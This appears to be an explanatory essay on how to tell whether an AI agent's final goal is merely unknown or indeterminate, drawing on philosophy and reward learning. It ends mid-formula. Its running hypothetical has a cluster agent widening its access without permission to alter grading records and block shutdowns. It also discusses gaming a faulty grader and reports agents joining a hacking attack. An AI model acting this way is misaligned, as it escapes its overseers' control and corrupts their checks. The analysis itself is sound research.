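# Indeterminate and merely uncertain final goals in predicting AI behaviour

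## Two ways of not knowing an AI's final goal

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, such as writing and running code, booking flights or administering servers. People who want to predict what an agent will do next usually ask what it is trying to achieve. Sometimes nobody can answer, and this can happen for two reasons. The agent may have a definite goal that observers have failed to find out. Or several goals may describe it equally well, and no fact, hidden or otherwise, makes one of them the right one. Philosophers call this lack of fact indeterminacy, and they have studied it mostly in connection with vague words such as "bald" and "heap". It matters in practice to AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from doing harm, because some of their best-known predictions concern systems whose goals nobody knows.

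*Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to work on the field's problems, answers the old objection that only software's operators have goals by noting that when an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. An agent's goal does not always come from a person. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, hundreds of AI agents took up another AI agent's goal of hacking the site. Mathematicians do not yet have definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure either one in a machine, so we have to rely on working definitions.

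### Final goals, instrumental goals and power

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a final goal. If a woman saves money to buy a house so that she can live near her children, saving money and buying the house are instrumental goals, and living near her children is, as far as this example goes, her final goal. Ethicists draw a similar line between extrinsic and intrinsic value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes intrinsic value as the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake". An agent drops an instrumental goal as soon as it learns that the goal no longer serves its final goal, so an observer who knows only the agent's instrumental goals can badly mispredict its behaviour when circumstances change.

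One can guess at people's final goals from common human nature. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, warned against doing this with machines. Under his "orthogonality thesis", how intelligent a machine is places almost no limit on what its final goal could be, so even a very intelligent one might only want to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

Decision theorists, who study how rational agents choose, represent a goal by a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that better satisfy the goal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow models the unknown desires of an imagined superintelligence as a utility function D, which gives each way the world might be, W, a real number D(W). Using this model doesn't require believing that the machine itself contains a table of numbers.

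An agent seldom knows for certain what an act will lead to, so it has to weigh each outcome by its probability. The expected value of an act *a* (also called its expected utility) is

EU(a) = P(w₁ | a) · U(w₁) + P(w₂ | a) · U(w₂) + …

with one term for each possible outcome w. Here P(w | a) is the probability of w if the agent does *a*, and U(w) is the utility of w. Expected utility theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sums it up, tells an agent to choose the act for which this total is highest. Real systems may fall short of that rule, and predictions based on it inherit the idealisation.

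Bostrom claims that certain instrumental goals, such as survival and acquiring resources, would help with almost any final goal, so an observer can expect a capable agent to pursue them while knowing virtually nothing about its final goal. More computers would help a machine that calculates digits of pi, and also one that makes paperclips. Other writers have added power to his list, meaning the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes or to bring them about more reliably. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalised the claim about power and found some truth in it, but doubted how much it can predict.

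### A computing cluster and three candidate goals

Suppose a company puts an AI agent in charge of its computing cluster, a few hundred machines that work together. The agent assigns jobs to machines and restarts whatever crashes, and a separate program grades each finished job. The engineers have watched it for months. Three descriptions of its final goal fit everything they know:

- G1: finish the assigned jobs.
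- G2: get high marks from the program that grades the jobs.
- G3: keep the cluster running as long as possible.

These are candidate goals, meaning final goals that fit what observers know about the system. All three have fitted so far because finished jobs earn good marks and a cluster can't finish jobs while it is down. Candidates can be much more alike than this. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives the example of a tennis player who may want to win a match, to win it within a certain margin, or to win it in less than a certain number of minutes.

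The agent now faces two choices. It discovers that it can expand its own access rights without permission, which would let it alter the grading records and cancel planned shutdowns. Separately, another department offers its spare machines free to anyone who wants them.

Some invented numbers illustrate how the goals affect these choices. With its present rights, the agent expects to finish 90 of the month's 100 jobs, earn 80 marks out of 100, and keep the cluster up for 200 days before a planned shutdown. If it widens its access, there is a one in ten chance that the engineers notice and suspend it, and the figures drop to 45 jobs, 40 marks and 50 days. If they don't notice, marks rise to 100 and days to 400, but jobs stay at 90 because they are limited by machine time. The expected number of jobs after widening is therefore 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 45 = 85.5, and the other entries in that column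 are calculated the same way. Using the spare machines carries no risk and improves all three figures a little.

| Candidate goal | Keeps present rights | Widens its access | Keeps present rights, accepts spare machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 (jobs finished) | 90 | 85.5 | 98 |
| G2 (marks) | 80 | 94 | 85 |
| G3 (days running) | 200 | 365 | 220 |

G2 and G3 favour wider access, but G1 does not. All three favour the spare machines. Values can be compared only within a row, because the rows are measured in different units (jobs, marks and days).

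One of the engineers assigns credences, or degrees of belief, of 0.6 to G1, 0.3 to G2 and 0.1 to G3. She assumes that the agent will do whatever its goal favours. Her probability that it widens its access is therefore 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.4, and her probability that it accepts the spare machines is 1. On her view, the agent either certainly will widen its access or certainly won't, and the 0.4 reflects only her uncertainty about which. She can reason this way because she assumes that exactly one of the three is its goal.

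### Where the word "determinately" goes

A visitor to a dark room may not know whether a patch of paint is red, but she can find out by turning on the light. With some reddish-orange patches, people still can't tell in daylight, even after someone has measured the wavelengths. Williams (2014) opens *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* with a patch of this kind and writes, "Sometimes, the facts run out."

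The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* describes this contrast as one between relative and absolute borderline cases. In a relative borderline case, the question has an answer, but the method being used can't find it. For example, a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index. In an absolute borderline case, no possible method of inquiry would answer the question, because the question is incomplete.

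A common way of handling absolute borderline cases is to consider all the reasonable places where one might draw the line. A ripe tomato has to count as red, and if one patch counts as red then a redder patch must too. The ways of drawing the line that meet every such requirement are the admissible ones, which Williams calls sharpenings. A statement is determinately true if it is true on all of them. "This patch is red" is indeterminate when it is true on some sharpenings and false on others. Fine concluded in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* that such a sentence is neither true nor false, since one could make it precise in either direction. "This patch is red or orange" is determinately true, although neither half of it is, because it is true wherever the line between the two colours falls.

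The same vocabulary carries over to goals. A goal is admissible for a system if no fact that could bear on the matter, known or unknown, rules it out. (Which facts do bear on it, whether the system's behaviour, its internal workings or its training, is a dispute of its own.) Candidates only have to fit what observers know, while admissible goals have to fit everything there is to know. Every admissible goal is therefore a candidate, but a candidate may turn out to be inadmissible. The two conditions are then:

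- **Uncertain goal:** some candidate is determinately the system's final goal, and observers do not know which.
- **Indeterminate goal:** determinately, some candidate is the system's final goal, but no candidate is determinately its final goal.

Uncertain and indeterminate final goals differ in the scope of "determinately". If D means "determinately" and Gᵢ means "candidate i is the final goal", an uncertain goal requires ∃i D(Gᵢ), which means that some candidate is determinately the goal. An indeterminate goal requires D(∃i Gᵢ) and the denial of ∃i D(Gᵢ), which means that it is determinate that some candidate is the goal, but no candidate is determinately the goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* describes the same pattern for heaps of wheat, in an approach on which it is true that there is some cut-off between heaps and non-heaps, but there is no particular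 number of grains of which it is true that it is the cut-off.

If the cluster agent's goal is merely uncertain, only one of the three candidates is admissible, and the engineers can't rule out the other two because their record is incomplete. If its goal is indeterminate, two or more candidates would remain admissible even with a complete record. Both conditions can occur together. For example, a full investigation might rule out G3 but neither G1 nor G2. In that case, the engineer's probability of 0.1 for G3 reflected ordinary ignorance, while her probabilities for G1 and G2 reflected it only in part, if at all.

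Williams adapts a story from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen to show why the difference matters. Alpha, who cares only about himself, is about to enter a machine called the Cabinet, and someone called Omega will come out. A broker offers to make Omega rich if Alpha pays a little now. On Williams's numbers, investing is worth +100 if Alpha is Omega and −100 if he is not, while refusing is worth +10 and −90. Suppose first that the machine works by chance, so that Alpha survives half the time and otherwise perishes, with a different person walking out. Investing then has an expected value of 0 and refusing has −40, so he should invest. Now suppose the machine changes Alpha so that it is indeterminate whether he survives. The four values are the same, but Alpha no longer has a chance of one half to multiply them by, and more physical detail about what will happen to him would not give him one.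 Similarly, if the agent's goal is indeterminate, it is no longer obvious what the engineer's 0.6 is a degree of belief in.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, think an AI system could really be like the patch. They wanted to label examples of AI systems deceiving people on purpose, which requires claims about what the systems believe and want. They point out that many different attributions of beliefs and goals could yield identical predictions in the situations that matter, and that there may be no "ground truth" about which one a system really has. They give the example of a person who arrives at the office and says he left his keycard at home. He certainly believes something about the card, but there may be no deeper fact about whether he believes he left it on the bed, in the bedroom, or on a flat surface somewhere. This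 is an argument from analogy and concerns beliefs more directly than goals, so it establishes only a possibility.

Some philosophers, called epistemicists, reject indeterminacy altogether. They hold that every vague word has a sharp boundary that people cannot locate, so the patch is either red or not, and what seems indeterminate is only unknown. On their view, one of the three goals in the cluster is the agent's, even if no investigation could reveal which, and the two definitions pick out easier and harder versions of the same problem. Many other philosophers find it incredible that everyday words could have such exact limits. But even those who accept indeterminacy have reason to be slow in diagnosing it, because a question that seems to have no answer may have one. For example, it may seem that nothing settles where a snake's tail begins, but it begins at the end of the rib cage.

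### Four conditions that resemble indeterminacy

A system's goal can be determinate even if an observer is still unsure what it is after much investigation.

The system may have no goals. Suppose the "agent" in charge of the cluster is a long list of fixed rules, which restart a machine when it fails and move jobs when a queue grows. Then G1, G2 and G3 all fit the record tolerably well and none of them is its goal, determinately so. For a goal to be indeterminate, it must be determinately true that one candidate or another is the goal, and here that condition fails. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), which sorts agents by the complexity of their goals, has "no goal" as its baseline and does not count an entity at that level as an agent. Gallow raises the same possibility for much more capable machines: most technology performs tasks for people without wanting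 anything except in a loose, metaphorical sense, so why should smart technology differ? He thinks it a fair worry and sets it aside for the sake of argument. For language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, the question of whether they have beliefs, desires and intentions at all is the subject of Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*

An agent may also have a settled mixture of goals, caring about jobs, marks and running time together and trading them off at fixed rates. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) includes the case of an agent whose developers train it on several goals at once, so that its behaviour is less than the best for any one of them. A mixture is one goal with one utility function, but an observer who tests such an agent against single goals will find that each fits imperfectly and may conclude that nothing settles which it has. The weights in a mixture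 also look just like credences, which makes the point easy to miss. Suppose the agent's utility is 0.6 × jobs + 0.3 × marks + 0.1 × days. Keeping its present rights is then worth 54 + 24 + 20 = 98, and widening its access is worth 51.3 + 28.2 + 36.5 = 116. This agent widens its access, and anyone who knows its goal should give that a probability of 1. The engineer, using the same three numbers as credences, arrived at 0.4. With a mixture of 0.8 × jobs + 0.2 × marks, keeping the present rights is worth 88 and widening them is worth 87.2, so anyone who knows that agent's goal can be equally certain that it will leave its rights alone.

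A settled goal that leaves some options unranked is harder to distinguish from an indeterminate goal. An agent might care about jobs and marks but have no rate of exchange between them, so that it prefers one option to another only if the option is at least as good on both counts and better on one. If keeping its present rights yields 90 jobs and 80 marks, and widening them yields 85.5 and 94, the agent prefers neither option. It is not indifferent between them, because any small improvement to one option would make an indifferent agent prefer it, whereas this agent would still have no preference if keeping its present rights yielded 91 jobs instead of 90. Decision theorists often represent such preferences by a set of utility functions, which is also the natural way to represent an indeterminate goal, so the two can have the same formal representation. The difference is again one of scope.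 With unranked options, it is determinate that the agent prefers neither. If nothing settles whether its goal is G1, which ranks one option higher, or G2, which ranks the other higher, it is determinate that the agent prefers one of them but not determinate which.

Goals can also change. A commenter in the online discussion *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* suggests that real learning systems have something close to a continuous distribution over possible goals, which depends strongly on the situation and shifts as the system meets new ones. Bostrom lists reasons why an agent might deliberately alter its final goals. For instance, it might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they will make deals with it. Smith and colleagues note that a change of context easily alters what a language model appears to believe, and that models readily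 treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. When a goal varies in this way, asking what it is resembles asking the time without naming a place. The question has an answer once the missing detail is supplied. Suppose the cluster agent pursues G1 on six days in ten, G2 on three and G3 on one. It tries to widen its access on four days in ten, so the engineer's 0.4 is the frequency of such days in the logs. But on each day there is a fact about which goal it has, and anyone who knew the schedule would predict every day correctly.

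## What would make it a fact that an AI has a particular goal

The engineer who gave G1 a credence of 0.6 assumed that one of her three candidates was the cluster agent's final goal. Whether she was right and which goals are admissible both depend on which facts make something a system's goal. Philosophers of mind have argued about this for decades, mostly with people and animals in view, and have looked for the deciding facts in a creature's behaviour, inner states and history. Nobody has a complete theory, and Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, admits that it isn't obvious one is possible.

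### Goals as the best interpretation of behaviour

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, asked how we could work out what a man called Karl believes and wants, and what his words mean, if we began by knowing all the physical facts about him and nothing else. Those facts include the mass and charge of every particle in him, his physical history, and how the physical facts depend on one another, from which we could learn what he would have done if things had gone differently. If we put an AI agent in Karl's place, the facts we have to work out include its final goal.

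Lewis answered with a set of constraints on any acceptable solution. Karl's beliefs and desires should make his movements rational, so if his arm goes up at a certain moment, raising it should be the best thing to do given those beliefs and desires. They should also be, as far as possible, the ones we would have in his place, which Lewis called a principle of charity. And Karl's beliefs should ordinarily show in what he is ready to say. As Piper notes in *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation*, Lewis found it hard to state a matching principle for desires, though he thought there probably should be one. The lack of such a principle is a problem for anyone who studies AI agents, since many agents can write fluent English about what they want.

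Donald Davidson, to whom Lewis was replying, allowed his interpreter to use only behaviour as evidence. In *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (1974), he pointed out that an interpreter can't know a speaker's beliefs in detail before she understands his words, so she has to work out both at once. If a man says "it's raining" under a clear sky, he may be wrong about the weather, or he may use "raining" to mean "sunny". Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter should presume that speakers mostly say what is true.

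Both projects descend from W. V. Quine's thought experiment about a linguist who has to translate an unknown language without a dictionary or a bilingual guide. A native says "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached parts of a rabbit, and with enough adjustments elsewhere in the dictionary, "undetached rabbit part" would fit everything the natives are ready to say. Quine concluded that two dictionaries could fit all possible evidence and still disagree, with no further fact about which was right. He therefore took the meaning to be indeterminate, not merely unknown. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* extends this conclusion to beliefs, claiming that there can never be a unique, correct way of determining what they are.

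Daniel Dennett turned interpretation into a general method of prediction, which he called the intentional stance. The predictor treats a thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires would make sense of it, and predicts that it will act on them. Dennett held that a system is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word" if the method works well on it (quoted in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025, *AI Wellbeing*). Philosophers call this view interpretationism.

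In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) assess how well an interpretation works by asking whether it predicts accurately, whether it does so over a wide range of circumstances, and whether its predictions are easy to derive. "The apple fell because it wanted to reach the ground" fails because nobody has an independent way of telling when an apple wants this. "She bought coffee because she wanted coffee" is far less accurate than a full account of her atoms, but it is much easier to use, and a friend can use it to predict that she won't want another cup after drinking several. Interpretationists don't require the desire to correspond to any neuron or other inner part.

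Two interpretations can tie because behaviour depends on both what a system wants and what it believes. Suppose the cluster agent leaves its access rights alone. G1 explains this if the agent thinks there is a one in ten chance that the engineers would notice it widening its access. But an agent that wants only high marks would also leave its rights alone if it thought the engineers were as likely to notice as not. If it assigns probability p to their noticing, it expects 100(1 − p) + 40p = 100 − 60p marks from widening its access, which is less than the 80 it would otherwise get when p is above 1/3. At p = 1/2 it expects 70. G3 fits too if p is above 4/7, because the agent would then expect fewer days of running from widening its access (400 − 350p) than from leaving it alone (200).

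More observation helps, but it may not settle which goal the agent has. The engineers could announce that nobody will be monitoring the cluster for a week. If the agent still leaves its rights alone, someone who favours G2 can say that it wants marks and didn't believe the announcement. The principle of charity is supposed to rule out such explanations when they give the agent unreasonable beliefs. If the logs show that the engineers notice one intrusion in ten, and the agent has read the logs, it is uncharitable to suppose that it thinks the chance of being noticed is one in two. If the logs contain so little evidence that both figures are reasonable, the tie remains. Lewis's charity also applies to desires, but this is of little use with machines if Bostrom is right that a machine of any intelligence could have almost any final goal, because what we would want in its place is then little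 evidence of what it wants.

Lewis's interpreter is better off than the engineers, because she also knows what the agent would do in situations that never arise. Decision theorists have proved that if an agent's preferences among a rich enough range of gambles are consistent in certain ways, one can work out probabilities and utilities that represent its beliefs and desires. An agent that wanted marks and overestimated the engineers' vigilance would then give itself away somewhere. But the theorems require a consistency that real systems may lack, and they don't help with two goals that favour the same act in every situation the system could be in. (Computer scientists have proved formal results about how many reward functions fit the same behaviour.)

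Other systems may also be relevant. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, wrote that he had posed his problem "in an unduly individualistic way", as if Karl were the only one of his kind. An AI system may have thousands of copies running in different companies. If nearly all of them plainly want their jobs finished, that seems to count in favour of G1 for a copy whose own behaviour is ambiguous. It is less clear whether an AI's kind includes every system with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts inside a network) or only those that also have the same instructions.

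Another problem is that no interpretation may fit current AI agents well. Coding agents break a task into steps, run tests and revise plans that fail, so Goldstein and Levinstein think they look at first like good cases for an interpretationist. But these agents get their objectives from a user's prompt and start each session from a blank slate. Their early training on text, their later fine-tuning, the operator's instructions and the user's request all influence what they do, with no clear order of priority. The result may be "a patchwork of competing dispositional sources" instead of a coherent set of desires. Goldstein and Levinstein regard the sensitivity of language models to small changes in wording as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that they have beliefs and desires.

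They suggest two replies that deserve further work. One is that each session is a separate agent, so an agent playing chess today wants to win, while the agent that was writing poems yesterday had no interest in chess. If so, the cluster agent may have a determinate goal in each session and no single goal across sessions. The other is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, underlies all the varied outputs, including the lies. This gives the engineers a fourth candidate, pleasing them, which would fit the record as well as G1, G2 and G3 do because they like finished jobs, high marks and a cluster that stays up.

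### Goals as states inside the system

Other philosophers, including representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, treat behaviour only as evidence of goals. They hold that to want something is to have an inner state that represents it and plays the right part in producing action. On this view, an AI system's final goal is whatever end is represented by the inner state that steers its planning. Two systems could therefore behave alike in every situation and still have different goals, whereas an interpretationist would have to say that their goals were the same, or that nothing distinguished them.

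Such a state is easy to find in some AI agents. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss language agents, in which a program surrounds a language model and keeps files of the agent's observations, plans and goals in plain English. Park and colleagues placed several in a simulated town, Smallville, and gave each a written backstory. One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The program passed this to the agent's planning module with a summary of its memories, and the agent invited every resident and asked what they would like to do at the party. One could learn this agent's goal by reading its file. If the cluster agent has a file that reads "finish the assigned jobs", and that sentence steers its plans, a representationalist has good reason to say that its goal is G1.

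It is much harder to find a goal that training has left in a network's weights. Chalmers explains that identifying the right concepts is not enough, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing the killing of humans or its avoidance. Identifying a whole proposition isn't enough either, since a system can represent a war as something that has happened or as something to bring about. He proposes a long-term project called thought logging, in which one system would keep a running list of another's goals and judgments. An entry might record that a program has the goal of winning its chess game and a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win it.

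To write such entries, researchers need to know what makes an inner state represent one thing and not another. Chalmers groups many existing answers into those based on information and those based on use. A unit in a network that is active when there are cats in the picture carries information about cats. If turning the unit up makes the system seek out cats, its use also connects it to cats. Information is a poor guide to goals, because a state that aims at a finished job has to be active while the job is unfinished. Use is a better guide. On one common principle, a system desires an outcome, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring about that outcome if its beliefs were true. But Chalmers observes that use theories "often leave many indeterminacies". This principle leaves some because it ties desires to beliefs, so the trade-off between G1 with one estimate of the engineers' vigilance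 and G2 with another can come up again inside the system.

The best experiments so far concern something closer to belief than to goals. Goldstein and Levinstein describe one in which Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello without giving it the rules. They then used probes, small programs trained to read a network's inner activity, to predict whether each of the sixty-four squares was black, white or blank, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. When the researchers altered the activity that represented a square, the model's moves changed to match the altered board, so the model was using the states the probes had found. Chalmers points out that this method does not obviously extend to goals. Researchers can train a probe for black squares because they know which squares are black, but to train a probe for goals they would need independent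 information about the system's goals.

Sparse auto-encoders are networks that break another network's activity into millions of separate features, without needing examples labelled in advance. Researchers used them on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, and found a feature that is active when the model is being sycophantic. Chalmers warns that a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, let alone sycophancy as a goal. Similarly, a feature in the cluster agent's network that responds to marks might be part of a goal or of a forecast of the next grade.

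Even if researchers one day overcome these difficulties and can read every state in the cluster agent's network, the facts could still fail to settle whether it has a final goal. They might find no state that represents an end. Some researchers think the Othello model chooses its moves with thousands of narrow rules, and the agent might restart machines and schedule jobs in the same way. A strict representationalist would then say that it determinately has no final goal. A less strict one would say that having a goal is a matter of degree, and that for some systems nothing settles whether the degree is high enough to count. Chalmers counts even a thermostat as having a goal in a loose sense, since it aims at a certain temperature.

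There might also be several such states. The file may contain the instruction "finish the assigned jobs" while a state in the network tracks expected marks and affects which plan the agent chooses. If one always prevails when they conflict, it is the better candidate for the goal. If they trade off at a fixed rate, the agent has a determinate mixed goal. But if which one prevails varies with the wording of the day's instructions, with no pattern that favours either, it is hard to see what would make one of them the final goal.

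Finally, there might be exactly one state whose content is unclear. Suppose that, throughout training, a job was finished whenever the database listed it as finished. A state that guided the agent towards both may represent the finished jobs or the database entries. Comparing the structure of the agent's inner states with the structure of the world might not help, because, as Goldstein and Levinstein note, different networks of things can stand in the same relations. What the state represents may also depend on the agent's surroundings. Chalmers recalls Hilary Putnam's argument that a person's word "water" refers to H₂O, while her double's, on a planet with a different but identical-looking liquid, refers to that liquid. If goals work the same way, an agent trained in a simulated cluster might have acquired a goal about simulated jobs. One of Chalmers's suggestions for such cases is to use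 a description such as "the clear liquid around here". For the cluster agent, that would be something like "whatever is in the queue", which is probably close enough for the engineers. It wouldn't settle whether the agent wants the jobs done or only listed as done.

### Goals as what training selected for

A diseased heart that can't pump blood is still for pumping blood. Many philosophers explain this by evolution. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped animals survive and reproduce. An orange juicer is for extracting juice because its designers meant it to be. Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that neither account suits ChatGPT. It has no ancestors, and its designers chose the training procedure but had little control over the resulting weights. They adapt the evolutionary account, proposing that a system's aims can come from its developmental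 history. In training, a setting of the weights meets some data and receives a score, and settings that score well influence the next round more than settings that score badly. Cappelen and Dever think it would be unacceptably anthropocentric to accept that feedback from evolution can create aims but deny that feedback from training can.

Goldstein and Levinstein reach a similar conclusion about what a network's states represent. They consider the objection that evolution works on random mutations, whereas training adjusts weights toward lower error. They reply that this difference doesn't matter, since both processes create a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

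However, one history can fit several descriptions. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of toads, whose perceptual states respond to small, dark, moving objects. Toads with these states caught more flies. On the philosopher Karen Neander's theory, the states represent small, dark, moving objects, but one could also argue that they represent flies, since flies fed the toads. Where toads evolved, small, dark, moving objects were flies often enough that either description fits the history. Suppose the company trained the cluster agent in simulations in which the grading program gave high marks to all and only the properly finished jobs. Every adjustment that made the agent better at finishing jobs also made it better at getting high marks.

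One way to break the tie is to look at what the training process responded to, which was the marks. If a faulty grader had given full marks to empty files, training would have produced an agent that submitted empty files. This suggests G2.

The comparison with evolution suggests a different answer, G1. Marks do in training what reproductive success does in evolution, and we don't say that a heart is for reproductive success. Neander defined the proper function of an organ as what organs of that type did to contribute to the fitness of the animal's ancestors. By analogy, the agent's goal would be what its earlier versions did to earn their marks, which was to finish jobs. A part of the network that restarts crashed machines might have the function of keeping the cluster running, which resembles G3, but that would be the part's function, not the final goal of the whole agent.

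Cappelen and Dever's own example also supports G1. The first stage of ChatGPT's training scores it on how well it predicts the next word. Yet they conclude that ChatGPT aims at truth, because millions of people wrote its training text and, they assume for the sake of argument, meant to say true things. If that reasoning is sound, we can also look past the cluster agent's marks to the intentions of the engineers, who wrote the grader to reward finished jobs. The philosopher Emma Borg objects that the norm for ChatGPT's outputs is plausibility, not truth. Cappelen and Dever answer that people are irrational and biased too, yet most theorists still think that people aim at truth. This shows that a system can aim at truth and often miss, but not that ChatGPT's training history gave it that aim rather than the aim of sounding plausible, which fits the scoring equally well. The history yields one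 goal only if there is a correct rule about how far back to trace the causes of selection. If there is no such rule, both G1 and G2 are admissible.

### One agent, three verdicts

Suppose a full investigation of the cluster agent finds the following. The agent widens its access when, based on the evidence, the chance of discovery is one in ten, but not when it is one in two. Its file contains the sentence "finish the assigned jobs", which it uses in every plan, but a learned state that tracks expected marks often determines which plan it chooses. Its developers trained it on marks from a grader they had designed to reward finished jobs.

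If the agent's beliefs follow the evidence, its behaviour fits only G2 of the three candidates, because only G2 favours widening its access in one case but not the other. G1 would never favour it if there was any chance of discovery. G3 would favour it even when the chance was one in two, since 400 − 175 = 225 days is more than 200.

| What fixes a goal | Relevant facts about this agent | Its final goal |
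|---|---|---|
| Best interpretation of behaviour | It risks discovery at one in ten but not at one in two | G2 |
| Inner state that steers planning | A written sentence about jobs and a learned state about marks both steer | Unsettled between G1 and G2 |
| What training selected for | Marks drove the training, and the engineers meant them to reward finished jobs | G1 or G2, depending on how far back one traces the causes |

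These verdicts support different predictions. If the grader breaks and starts awarding full marks for empty files, an agent whose goal is G2 in the interpretationist's sense should start submitting them as soon as it discovers the fault. Someone who says on historical grounds that the agent's goal is G1 can expect the same behaviour, and say that the agent is failing at its aim of finishing jobs, as a diseased heart fails to pump. Goals in this historical sense help to identify failures, but they are a weaker guide to what the agent will do next. Goals in the representationalist's sense are a better guide, provided that the state representing the goal continues to steer the agent's plans in the new situation.

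When the theories disagree, one of them may be correct without our knowing which. In that case, the agent's goal is as settled as that theory makes it, and our doubts about the theory are ordinary uncertainty. But there may be no fact about which theory is the correct account of the word "goal". Chalmers thinks that there are several notions close to "belief" and "desire", and that disputes about which one is the real thing are at least partly verbal. Goldstein and Levinstein mention but don't pursue the possibility that language models differ so much from existing minds that there is no determinate fact about how our concepts apply to them. On either view, the cluster agent's goal could be indeterminate even if every theory picked out a single goal. An engineer could often avoid this kind of indeterminacy by saying which notion she means, but that wouldn't resolve a tie between goals within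 the theory she had chosen.

### Whether the best theory always picks a winner

Lewis wrote that if someone proved to him that all the constraints found so far allowed two perfect solutions for Karl, that would only prove that we had not yet found all the constraints. Simplicity is an obvious constraint to add. If the company retires the agent in 2029, the goal "finish the assigned jobs until the end of 2030 and then erase them all" fits everything that the agent ever does. A preference for simple goals explains why nobody would take that goal seriously.

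A critic can object that simplicity depends on one's language. With a single word for finishing jobs until the end of 2030 and then erasing them, that goal would be as short to state as any other. Lewis's answer was that some properties are more natural than others, whatever words people have. *Putnam's Paradox* uses this idea to explain how words can refer to one thing when countless strange alternatives would fit what people say, and Lewis had already applied it to thought in an earlier paper. This idea works well against contrived goals such as the one about 2030. It does much less to separate G1 from G2 and G3, since finished jobs, marks and days of running are all ordinary things that people keep records of, and none seems plainly more natural than the others.

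Even so, a defender of determinate goals can say that if we score each candidate by how well it fits and how simple it is, two candidates will almost never tie. Suppose that "finish the assigned jobs" correctly predicts 950 of the agent's last 1,000 decisions, while "finish the assigned jobs, but prefer higher marks whenever that loses only one job" predicts 980. The short description has four words and the long one has fourteen. If we subtract c points for each word, the scores are 950 − 4c and 980 − 14c, so one description scores higher unless c is exactly 3.

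But which description scores higher depends on c, the penalty per word. The short one does if c is more than three points, and the long one does if it is less. Something would have to make one value of c the right one. The same question arises for Lederman and Mahowald's tests, which balance accuracy and range against ease of use without specifying how much weight each gets. Ease of use also depends on who is making the predictions, since a rule that is too hard for a person to apply by hand may be easy for another computer. If a range of values for c is reasonable and 3 lies inside it, each goal scores higher for some reasonable value. By the definition of indeterminacy used for colours and heaps, it is then indeterminate which goal the agent has.

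Someone who finds this unacceptable can follow the epistemicists and say that there is a correct penalty for using a word, even if no investigation could discover it. The agent's goal would then be merely uncertain, and the engineer could keep assigning credences to the candidate goals. But she would also have to accept that an undetectable difference in that penalty could decide whether the agent wants only to finish its jobs or also cares about its marks, even though its weights, its history and everything it would ever do were the same.

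## When several goals fit the same behaviour

The two descriptions that tied at a penalty of three points per word each failed to fit some of the agent's decisions. Goals can also tie when each fits every decision, and computer scientists have worked out in detail how far such ties extend.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a program with numerical rewards. Its standard mathematical model includes the states the world can be in, the actions the agent can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, so a reward of 10 that arrives in two steps counts as γ² × 10 now. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total of discounted reward. The reward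 function serves as the final goal in this model.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its policy. Ng and Russell (2000) set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assuming that the agent acts optimally. Engineers working on self-driving cars, for example, would rather not specify exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign, so they extract the drivers' reward function from records of human driving. Copying what the drivers do would be useful only while conditions stay the same. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) explain in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, predicting what agents will do in a changed environment requires knowing the specific rewards they face. People want to know an AI system's final goal for the same reason.

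Many reward functions fit any given policy. The simplest gives zero to everything, which makes every policy optimal, so it fits whatever the agent did. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) notes that more observation doesn't help, since an agent that cares about nothing may happen to behave like one that cares about something. An algorithm that always recognised indifferent agents would sometimes have to misjudge agents that do care about something. Ng and Russell dealt with the problem by preferring some reward functions to others. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), their preferences included reward functions that make the observed policy beat its nearest rival by a wide margin, and ones with small rewards. These preferences produce a usable answer, but they give no reason to think that the agent's actual reward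 has a wide margin.

Other ties involve rewards that look perfectly sensible. Multiplying every reward by two, or adding one to each, leaves the best policy the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a less obvious change with the same property, called potential shaping. Take any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and replace the reward R for going from state s to state s′ by

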